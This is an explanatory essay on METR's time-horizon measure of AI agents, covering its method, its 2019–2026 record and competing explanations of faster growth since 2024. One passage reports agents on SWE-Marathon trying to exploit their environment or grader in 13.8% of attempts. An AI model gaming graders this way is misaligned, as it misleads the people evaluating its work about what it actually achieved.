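# Faster growth in AI agents' time horizons since 2024: one-time shift or lasting acceleration?

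## What a time horizon is, and how its growth changed in 2024

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An agent here means a language model that uses tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a web browser over many steps to reach a goal. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with about 30 staff, introduced the measure in March 2025. According to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express, METR gets its money mainly from private philanthropies, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash.

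From 2019 to 2025, the best time horizon doubled about every seven months, but among models released since 2024 it has doubled about every three. The faster pace may be a one-time shift to a new rate, a temporary increase, or part of a trend that keeps getting steeper, and forecasts depend heavily on which it is. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, uses OpenAI's model o1 as an example. Going from o1's horizon of 39 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. It would take 0.6 years longer if o1's true horizon were half the estimate, and 4.8 years longer if the doubling time were twice as long. At 89 days per doubling, the pace METR measured for models since 2024, it would take just under two years.

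### How METR gets the number

METR's first task suite, now labelled TH1, held 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely contains a password. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. The longest tasks take eight hours or more, such as writing custom code for graphics processors so that a tool for testing trading strategies runs 30 times faster.

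METR timed people on these tasks. Its own staff did the shortest ones, and professionals with about five years' experience on average did the rest, working in the same computer environment as the agents and earning bonuses for success and speed. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs 20 minutes and another needs 80, the task counts as 40 minutes long. David Rein, a co-author, explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that some people take far longer than others and the slowest times would dominate an ordinary average. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

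Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. A program scored the attempts, and METR counted each as a success or a failure, depending on whether it reached a threshold set at human performance. To each agent's results METR fitted a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

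Here $p$ is the probability that the agent succeeds, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply $p$ falls as tasks get longer. The fit yields $h$ and $\beta$. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is 50%. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which $p$ is 80% on the same curve. It is always shorter than the 50% horizon because $p$ falls as tasks get longer.

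Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so $\beta \ln(59/15)$ must equal $\ln 4$, which makes $\beta$ very close to 1. If $\beta = 1$, the formula simplifies to $p = h/(h+t)$. The predicted success rate is then 59/64, or 92%, on a five-minute task, about 20% on a four-hour task, and 11% on an eight-hour task. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore fails about half of one-hour tasks but can sometimes complete tasks that are several hours long.

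The formula uses the logarithm of human time, so it treats equal ratios of human time as equal steps in difficulty. Human time predicts success well. In the 2025 paper, a straight line in the logarithm of human time accounted for 83% of the variation in models' average success rates. But the steps are not quite even. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption of equal steps and refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

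A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work unattended. METR's web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists corrections to this and similar misreadings. Agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can differ widely from one task to another. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times used for comparison are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer or a new hire. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own code, the contractors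 took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues.

### The record from 2019 to 2026

The table below gives the time horizons of some leading models. METR revised its task suite in January 2026, and the second version, TH1.1, has 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer. Most of the rows come from METR's announcement of that revision. The GPT-2 value comes from a short web summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the GPT-3.5 value from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the o1 value from Kwa and colleagues. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Cotra, a METR researcher.

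| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – | TH1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | – | TH1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | TH1.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | – | TH1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | TH1.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | TH1.1 |
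| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | TH1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | TH1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | TH1.1 |

METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026, so the January values are not exactly the ones it publishes now. The list stops at Claude Opus 4.6 because the suite has too few hard tasks to measure much stronger models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Even the 12-hour figure is imprecise. Cotra says she does not take it literally, and points out that the suite has few very long tasks and that their human completion times are more often guessed than measured. A successor suite, TH2, did not arrive until November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,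 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced it.

METR calculates a doubling time from such a record by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Kwa and colleagues got 212 days for 2019–2025, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. In January 2026, with more models, METR got 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days (107 to 161) for models since 2023, and 89 days (no interval given) for models since 2024. Some of the drop in the two later figures reflects the change of tasks between suites. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

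The three doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days are good evidence that growth was faster late in the period than early, but they are little evidence that it is still getting faster, because their windows overlap. The models since 2024 are also in the window since 2023, and both sets are in the longest one. If the pace had changed exactly once, at the start of 2024, a line fitted from 2023 would mix a year of the old pace with two years of the new and give a doubling time somewhere in between.

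Kwa and colleagues had already seen a hint of the speed-up in March 2025. In exploratory work, they measured two models from 2023 and seven from 2024, and found that the horizon doubled about every six months, or about every three among the 2024 models alone. They judged these data too limited to extrapolate from, and wrote the very short tasks partly so that they could extend the trend back to GPT-2. Over this longer period, the doubling time was seven months. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were above the long-run trend, and although the gap was hard to tell from noise, it remained when the method changed, for example by giving credit for partial success. The 2024–2025 trend was based on only six models, so the paper treated it as a less certain alternative. If it held, a one-month horizon would arrive in 2027 or early 2028 instead of around late 2029.

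The slopes are more reliable than the uncertain points they rest on. If a suite happens to contain easy tasks of a given length, every model's horizon comes out too high together and the slope barely changes, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any single horizon. An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports them on one source of error, the uncertainty in the human times. When this uncertainty was carried through the whole calculation, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The reanalysis could not check whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time itself.

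### Reinforcement learning and reasoning models

Most explanations of the speed-up start from a change in how companies train their models. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The model attempts a task, something checks the result (whether code passes its tests, say, or a mathematics answer is right), and training makes the choices that led to a good result more likely. After very many attempts, the model picks up habits that text prediction alone teaches poorly, such as testing its own work or giving up on an approach that fails. A reasoning model has learned, largely through RL, to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Lee calls o1 OpenAI's first reasoning model. Companies also apply RL to agentic tasks, which take many steps with tools, and Kwa and colleagues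 call this "agency training".

It is easy to see why such training would lengthen time horizons in particular, since a long task offers many chances to go wrong and an agent has to recover from most of them. Kwa and colleagues sorted the failed runs of two models by cause. A version of GPT-4 from November 2023 had got stuck repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures; o1 had done so in 2 of 32. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because o1's failures came on harder tasks.)

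OpenAI has since published figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining alone. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, score nearly the same, and infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. OpenAI says it had little test data for the measure, so the similarity could be partly an artefact. If the similarity is real, it fits the timing of the speed-up well.

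RL needs a checkable result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, contrasts coding and mathematics, where a program can verify the answer, with work such as choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to show. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI looked for a speed-up across several measures of AI ability and found one in three, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. A program also scores every one of METR's tasks in TH1. The time horizon therefore tracks the kind of work on which RL should help most, and a speed-up there need not mean an equal speed-up in other kinds of work.

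### Three curves through the same points

On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, each doubling of the horizon takes up the same height. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it appears as a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. Superexponential growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, so its line bends upward. Each of the three readings of the speed-up corresponds to a different shape on this chart.

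On the *one-time shift* reading, the growth rate changed once: time horizons doubled about every seven months until about 2024, and have doubled at a faster, steady rate since. Statisticians call the date of such a change a breakpoint. On this reading, RL is a lasting addition to the ways of improving a model, and gains would continue at the new rate for as long as companies keep extending RL.

Under the *temporary boost* reading, the trend line has a second kink. The slope steepens while companies scale up RL from a small base, then falls back to roughly its old value once the easy gains are gone. Agents keep the gains they made, so the line then runs parallel to its old course but higher.

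On the *sustained acceleration* reading, the doubling time was already shrinking before 2024 and will keep shrinking, and the apparent kink comes from fitting two straight lines to a smooth curve. RL may be one of several causes, with others to follow. The obvious candidate for a later cause is automation of AI research, since better agents could help build the next ones.

Kwa and colleagues raised the first two possibilities in 2025. They wrote that agency training might keep time horizons growing faster than the old trend, or might bring a one-time gain from "picking low-hanging fruit". They leaned towards a faster rate.

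Current data cannot easily distinguish a line with a kink in 2024 from a smooth curve, as a rough calculation from the table shows. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the horizon doubled 6.7 times in 49 months, or once every 7.3 months. If that trend continued until the start of 2024 and then changed abruptly, the horizon must have doubled about every four months from then on to reach Claude Opus 4.6's level. A parabola through the same three models has a doubling time that shrinks smoothly, from about 11 months in early 2019 to just under 4 in February 2026. Between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the two curves never differ by more than 0.6 of a doubling, a factor of about 1.5 in the horizon. METR's interval covers a factor of four for GPT-5 and a factor of twelve for Claude Opus 4.6. Some errors are common to all the models, which makes the curves somewhat easier to tell apart than those intervals suggest,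 but very few models date from before 2023, when a bend and a straight line should look most different.

The temporary boost is even harder to distinguish from the one-time shift, because the two curves are identical until the second kink. If the slowdown came in the spring of 2026, the horizon six months later would be little more than one doubling below the faster line, and by then the best models had already reached the limit of what TH1.1 can measure.

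## The case for a one-time shift to a faster steady rate

The case for a one-time shift is that around 2024 AI developers began scaling up RL on checkable and agentic tasks, while continuing to pretrain models with more computing power on more text. Scaling up both should lengthen time horizons faster than scaling up pretraining alone. Because developers can add RL only once, this account gives no reason to expect the rate to rise again.

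### How RL lengthens the tasks an agent can complete

An RL run on agentic tasks needs a large supply of task environments. For software work, an environment might be a copy of a real project with a known bug, plus a terminal where the agent can read files, edit them and run programs. The run also needs an automatic grader, typically a set of hidden tests that pass only if the bug is gone. The agent attempts each task many times, with some randomness in its choices, so some attempts can succeed while others fail. In a common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the training program compares each attempt's score with the average for that task and reinforces the attempts that beat it. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution, but some attempts have to succeed, because if they all fail, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the task.

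According to *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2025, most applications of RL to language models up to then were single-turn, meaning the model got a mathematics problem or a coding exercise, wrote one answer and received one reward. A software agent instead has to act dozens of times, reading the result of each command before choosing the next. The record of its work can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

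Training on whole attempts targets the weakness that most limits time horizons. Kwa and colleagues observed that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge for a single step. Suppose an agent independently has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake on each step. Its chance of completing $n$ steps is $0.99^n$, which falls to one half at 69 steps. If training halves the rate of fatal mistakes, that number doubles to 138. Training could also halve the rate by teaching the agent to repair three quarters of its mistakes instead of half. On a five-step task, the same improvement would only raise the success rate from 95% to 98%.

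Real agents do better on long tasks than this calculation implies, partly because some long tasks consist of steps that are easy for the agent. With a constant error rate, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete only 0.4% of eight-hour tasks, whereas METR's fitted curve gives about 11%. Still, the calculation shows how a steady fall in unrepaired errors could produce exponential growth, since each halving of the error rate doubles the time horizon.

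Developers can also use a model's occasional successes on long tasks for RL. If a model with a one-hour horizon attempts many eight-hour tasks, roughly one attempt in nine should succeed, and training can reinforce what the model did in the successful ones. Once its horizon reaches eight hours, the model will sometimes succeed at 64-hour tasks, and developers can train on those. RL could keep lengthening horizons this way, as long as developers can build the longer tasks and pay for the attempts.

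Longer tasks make this harder. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPROUT* that successes are scarce on long software tasks because one small error can spoil a whole attempt. Their method saves the state of the agent and its computer partway through an attempt, then starts several new attempts from that point, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the part it got right. Qwen3.8-27B, a language model, scored 13.9 points higher on three benchmarks of long coding tasks when trained with this method than with standard GRPO, and each training step took 39.5% less time.

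Very long tasks take a lot of computing power to attempt, and their graders are hard to secure. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recorded an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt on 20 such tasks, with a maximum of 877 million. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent tried to exploit the environment or the grader instead of doing the work. If the grader rewards such an attempt during training, the agent learns to cheat, so longer tasks need better graders as well as more computing power. However, developers may not need a separate environment for every kind of work. The open-source agent in *KLong* (2026) was trained for extremely long tasks, and its gains carried over to other coding tasks.

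A one-time shift to a faster steady rate requires these forces to roughly cancel out, and it isn't obvious that they do. In the discussion of the forecast *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), one commenter expected each doubling to be easier than the last in some respects, but reinforcement learning to become harder as tasks lengthen. An AI learning to do eight-month tasks might need more than two months for a single attempt, which makes a two-month doubling time hard to imagine. The commenter considered it an open question which effect is stronger.

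### A jump in level or a change in slope

RL might have raised the trend line without making it steeper. Suppose developers find a trick that doubles any model's horizon, such as an instruction that gets agents to check their work. Every later model benefits, so the line on a logarithmic chart moves up by one doubling and then continues at its old slope. With a seven-month doubling time, models would stay seven months ahead of the old trend. A steeper slope requires something that adds extra doublings every year. RL can do this only if developers keep increasing the computing power, the number of environments or the length of attempts they use for it.

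Some of the benefits of RL are probably one-off. Once agents have almost stopped repeating actions that don't work, as o1 had, they have little left to gain from repeating them even less. But Megan Kinniment of METR told IEEE Spectrum that models had gradually become less likely to get stuck since ChatGPT, and potentially before that. If so, RL on agentic tasks in 2024 can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

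A one-time jump is easy to mistake for a faster growth rate when the record is short. An August 2025 Redwood Research forecast put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. It described the data as consistent with a "one-time bump" when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, followed by growth close to the historical rate.

Later models make a single jump at o3 look unlikely, though the data don't rule it out. The time horizon rose from o3's 121 minutes to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in just under ten months, which is 2.6 doublings, or one about every 3.8 months. If the doubling time after o3 had been seven months, the horizon in February 2026 would have been about 5.3 hours, at the very bottom of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

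Epoch AI found signs of both a jump and a steeper slope. It compared how well several curves fit the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, METR's time horizons, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across the three, two separate straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Some smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well.

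Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. That is nearly double the earlier rate, and a fall in the time horizon's doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 would speed up the horizon's growth by about the same factor.

Neither analysis separates the effect of RL from the effects of letting models use more computing power for each answer and write out their reasoning, which developers also began doing within a few months. A fourth measure that Epoch AI examined, WeirdML V2, gives some reason to credit RL in particular. It gives a model five chances to submit working code without external tools, and scores on it showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent RL training hasn't focused on this kind of task. However,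 only about a year of the results come from before reasoning models, so a real change could easily fail to show up in them.

### A toy model with two inputs

A small model makes it possible to work out how much of the faster pace would last. It is an illustration built on round assumptions, so its output isn't a forecast:

$$D = a\,C + b\,R$$

Here $D$ is the number of times the horizon doubles in a year, and $C$ and $R$ are the same for total computing power and the computing power used for RL. The numbers $a$ and $b$ convert doublings of $C$'s and $R$'s inputs, respectively, into doublings of the horizon. Since $a$ comes from the old trend, it also includes the effects of better algorithms and anything else that improved alongside computing power.

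Before 2024, the horizon doubled about every 7 months, or about 1.71 times a year. If total computing power grew fourfold a year, which is two doublings, and RL contributed almost nothing, then $a = 1.71/2 = 0.86$.

Suppose that after 2024 RL computing power grew 30-fold a year, or 4.9 doublings, while total computing power kept its old pace. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 109 days, or 3.6 months, for models since 2024 on the old task suite. That is 3.33 doublings of the time horizon a year. Total computing power still accounts for 1.71 of these, so RL must account for the other 1.62, which gives $b = 1.62/4.9 = 0.33$.

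The computing power used for RL can't outgrow total computing power forever, because it is part of the total. If it began at 1% of the total and both grew at these rates, RL would use all the computing power in about 2.3 years. At some point before then, RL's growth has to slow to the same rate as the total's. Both inputs then double twice a year, so $D = 2 \times (0.86 + 0.33) = 2.37$, and the time horizon's doubling time settles at about 5 months.

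Doubling every five months is slower than growth during the ramp-up but faster than the old trend. On these assumptions, the shift is lasting, but only about two fifths of the speed-up seen in 2024 and 2025 remains. This fraction is $C/R$, the growth of total computing power divided by the growth of RL during the ramp-up, both measured in doublings. If RL grew faster than assumed, less of the speed-up would last, because the same speed-up would have come from more doublings of RL, each contributing less.

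The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Value of $b$ | Settled doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 5.1 months |
| RL computing power grew 10-fold a year | 0.49 | 4.5 months |
| RL computing power grew 100-fold a year | 0.24 | 5.5 months |
| Horizon doubled every 89 days during the ramp-up | 0.49 | 4.5 months |
| Growth rate rose by only 40% during the ramp-up | 0.14 | 6.0 months |
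| Each doubling of RL adds half as much after the ramp-up | 0.33, then 0.17 | 5.9 months |
| Total computing power later grows only twofold a year | 0.33 | 10.1 months |
| Pretraining stopped contributing in 2024 | 0.68 | 8.8 months |

The exact growth rate of RL makes little difference, because anything from 10-fold to 100-fold a year leaves a doubling time of 4.5 to 5.5 months. The size of the speed-up matters somewhat more. The 89-day figure comes from METR's newer task suite, while Epoch AI reported the 40% rise for the time horizon and dated the change to October 2024. Even the smaller rise leaves a pace slightly faster than the old one.

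The shift depends on companies continuing to expand their computing power at roughly the past rate. If that growth falls below about 2.7-fold a year, the horizon doubles no faster than it did before 2024, even with RL. With twofold growth, the horizon doubles about every 10 months, compared with every 14 with the old input alone.

The result also fails if pretraining has lost most of its effect. In that case, RL produced nearly all the recent growth while growing at a rate it can't sustain. If $a$ is below about 0.30, roughly a third of its former value, growth settles at a slower rate than the trend before 2024.

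There is some evidence that $a$ did fall. OpenAI's figures show GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 predicting text about equally well after pretraining. According to a comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, the horizon of models without long reasoning rose only from 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 9 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024. If pretraining alone was lengthening horizons at this rate, $a$ had fallen to about 0.36, and the settled doubling time would be 6.7 months, almost back to the old 7.

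But two models are weak evidence, and slow progress needn't mean that pretraining no longer works. The Redwood Research forecast says GPT-5 probably didn't use a substantially better pretrained model, and takes this as a sign that OpenAI considered RL the better investment. If companies have only held back on larger pretraining runs, they could return to them. The comment itself concludes instead from the near-plateau that the later acceleration may have come partly from an undisclosed breakthrough other than RL.

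Adding the two inputs is a strong assumption, because RL can only reinforce behaviour that a model already sometimes produces, so a better pretrained model may make RL more productive. Repeated RL on a fixed pretrained model may also have diminishing returns, a possibility raised in the same forecast. If returns fell to zero, $b$ would too, and the doubling time would go back to 7 months, making the faster growth a temporary boost.

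### Who comes near this view, and what could follow RL

Few people have argued for a one-time shift at length, but several have come close. One commenter on *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* thought that the recent doubling time of about four months already reflected the easy gains from RL on coding and rapid growth in the computing power models use to answer. More such gains would therefore bring "a continuation of the fast trend, not another acceleration". In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox also writes that METR's chart seems to contain two trends, with the faster one starting in 2024.

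The Redwood Research forecast was for a doubling time of around 170 days (5.6 months) over the following two years. This is close to the toy model's settled rate, though the forecaster used a different method and thought slightly superexponential growth was plausible.

In the discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a commenter who works with METR's code guessed that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks that companies can train on with RL, but would keep to the seven-month trend on more realistic work. One reason was that the commenter had seen a growing gap between what models could do on well-defined tasks and what they could do in METR's own code. The commenter expected this pattern to end if companies learned to apply RL to realistic tasks, or if RL ran into diminishing returns.

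In November 2026, AI models still lagged at work that requires a lot of judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

One objection is that developers who added one new input can add another. If each addition raised the growth rate, a series of one-time shifts would amount to sustained acceleration. Commenters on the Redwood Research forecast list several candidates, including new model architectures and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while it works.

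A defender of the one-time shift can reply that new methods have always been part of the trend. Between 2019 and 2024, developers taught models to follow instructions, got them to reason step by step and connected them to tools, yet the horizon kept doubling about every seven months. A steady supply of improvements may have kept the growth rate constant. To raise that rate, a new method would have to keep adding doublings for years, as pretraining and RL have, and such methods may be rare.

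Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has put the chance of a major breakthrough at perhaps 8% a year, according to the same comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*. That would be about 22% over three years. He meant a breakthrough big enough to produce superhuman coders within a year or two, but a smaller one could still change the slope.

The reply is weaker against AI systems that speed up AI research, because they could make every other input more productive. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings of METR's November 2026 report on an investigation inside Anthropic. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own version of the ECI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and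 thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of it. In its overall assessment, METR used a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, which already included the RL speed-up.

METR's explanation depends on the difference between a sudden jump and a faster rate of growth. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises METR as arguing that a hiring spree, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted so long. METR's best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

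These findings concern one company and a benchmark index, and they don't directly measure time horizons. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence METR found most informative. The findings are still the most serious evidence against treating 2024 as the only shift. In the toy model, AI's help with research would be a third term. If that help grew at a constant rate, the doubling time would fall once more and then stay steady. If longer time horizons made the help grow faster, each improvement would speed up the next, and the doubling time would keep shrinking.

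## The case for a temporary boost that fades

In both the temporary-boost and one-time-shift explanations, the faster growth comes from scaling up RL. They differ on how much of the faster growth remains once RL compute can grow no faster than total training compute (the computing power used to train a model). RL began as a tiny share of that total, so companies could at first multiply it many times with little increase in the total cost of training.

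In early 2026, after METR released TH1.1, one forecaster quantified this argument, putting the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old seven-month pace. The forecaster's best guess was that growth would start slowing in 2026 and return fully to the seven-month pace in 2027. Time horizons would then remain about ten times as long as under the old trend.

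The tenfold gain is easy to check. If a boost lasts $T$ months and shortens the doubling time from $d_0$ to $d_1$, the lasting gain is

$$G = 2^{\,T(1/d_1 - 1/d_0)}$$

Over two years, a doubling time of 3.5 months gives 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 at seven months, so the faster pace makes time horizons 10.8 times as long as they would otherwise be. This factor is sensitive to both the doubling time and how long the fast pace lasts. With a doubling time of four months, it would be only six. If the 3.5-month pace lasted through 2025 and then slowed evenly over 2026, it would be nearly 20.

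The record so far is closer to the low end. If time horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023, they would have reached just under two hours by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours is about six times that, though METR's interval runs from 3 to 35 times.

If the boost fades, models could take over a year longer to reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours). Getting there from 12 hours takes 3.8 doublings, which models would complete around March 2027 at the fast pace and around May 2028 at the old one.

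### How quickly RL runs out of room

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all the companies were still spending little on RL. He said that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million brought huge gains, and that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and billions. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, which quotes him, gathers the little that companies had disclosed by mid-2025. OpenAI said that it had trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, a figure that almost certainly covers only the RL stage. o3 came out just four months after o1, while total training compute was growing only about fourfold a year.

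Suppose RL starts at a share $s_0$ of total training compute and grows tenfold every $m$ months. After $t$ months, its share is

$$s(t) = s_0\,\frac{10^{\,t/m}}{4^{\,t/12}}$$

If RL starts at 1% of the total and grows tenfold every four months, it reaches half after 8.5 months. The table shows how long this takes for other starting shares and growth rates.

| RL's share at the start | Tenfold every 3 months | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 5 months |
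|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.0 | 8.5 | 11.3 |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 13.5 | 18.0 |
| 0.01% | 13.1 | 18.5 | 24.7 |

A reasonable guess is that RL made up 1% of training compute at the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that scored about as well as o1, used about 6 × 10²³ operations for RL, at a cost of about $1 million. The largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶ operations, so R1's RL stage used less than 1% as much compute. Starting from a 1% share at o1's release in December 2024, RL would reach half of all training compute between June and November 2025.

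After that, a company that gave RL the other half as well would only double it once more. RL's growth would have to fall from a thousandfold a year to fourfold, or from 3 factors of ten to 0.6. If each factor of ten keeps adding the same amount to the horizon, RL's contribution falls by four fifths. In the two-input model from the previous section, fourfold RL growth would lead to a settled doubling time of 5.9 months, nearer to the old seven months than to the 3.6 of the ramp-up.

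At least one company seems to have reached this point on schedule. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord cites a chart from xAI's July 2025 launch of Grok 4 suggesting that the company had spent about as much compute on RL as on pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite at this point but probably close. The table below shows estimates of each model's RL compute relative to its own pretraining compute. The values for o1 and o3 are round numbers that Ord uses as an illustration.

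| Model | RL compute relative to pretraining | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 0.01% | Epoch AI |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | under 1% | Epoch AI |
| o1 (OpenAI) | about 1% | Ord |
| o3 (OpenAI) | about 10% | Ord |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 100% | Ord, from xAI's chart |

The low figures for Microsoft and Nvidia are weak evidence about the leading models. Before the RL stage, both companies trained their models on worked solutions, many of them from other reasoning models, so they got much of the benefit of RL while doing less of it themselves.

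Besides compute, Epoch AI mentions that progress could be limited by the supply of suitable training problems, which have to be hard, varied and checkable, and by the cost of the many experiments developers run to learn which problems and rewards work. But it adds that most of the progress in reasoning models might have come from better data and algorithms, in which case progress could continue after growth in RL compute slows.

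### What another tenfold increase buys

Ord argues that RL has very poor returns, and that companies accepted them only because RL started out so cheap. He begins with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing its score on AIME, a mathematics competition. Letting the model write 100 times as many tokens raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 roughly fits this, with a rise from 26% to 88% for 10,000 times as much.

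He then compares RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier estimates suggest that a similar gain takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute, which a model uses to produce its answers. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, so a gain of this size would take about a million times as much RL compute. The link between inference and training has some independent support. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference, while Ord's figures imply about 32 times.

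Ord estimated that by October 2025 companies had already scaled up RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Further scaling is far more expensive. If RL and pretraining each cost one unit, ten times as much RL raises the total from two units to eleven, a 5.5-fold increase. Each tenfold increase after that multiplies the total cost by nearly ten. He expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from a tenfold increase in RL, after which scaling would no longer be cheap.

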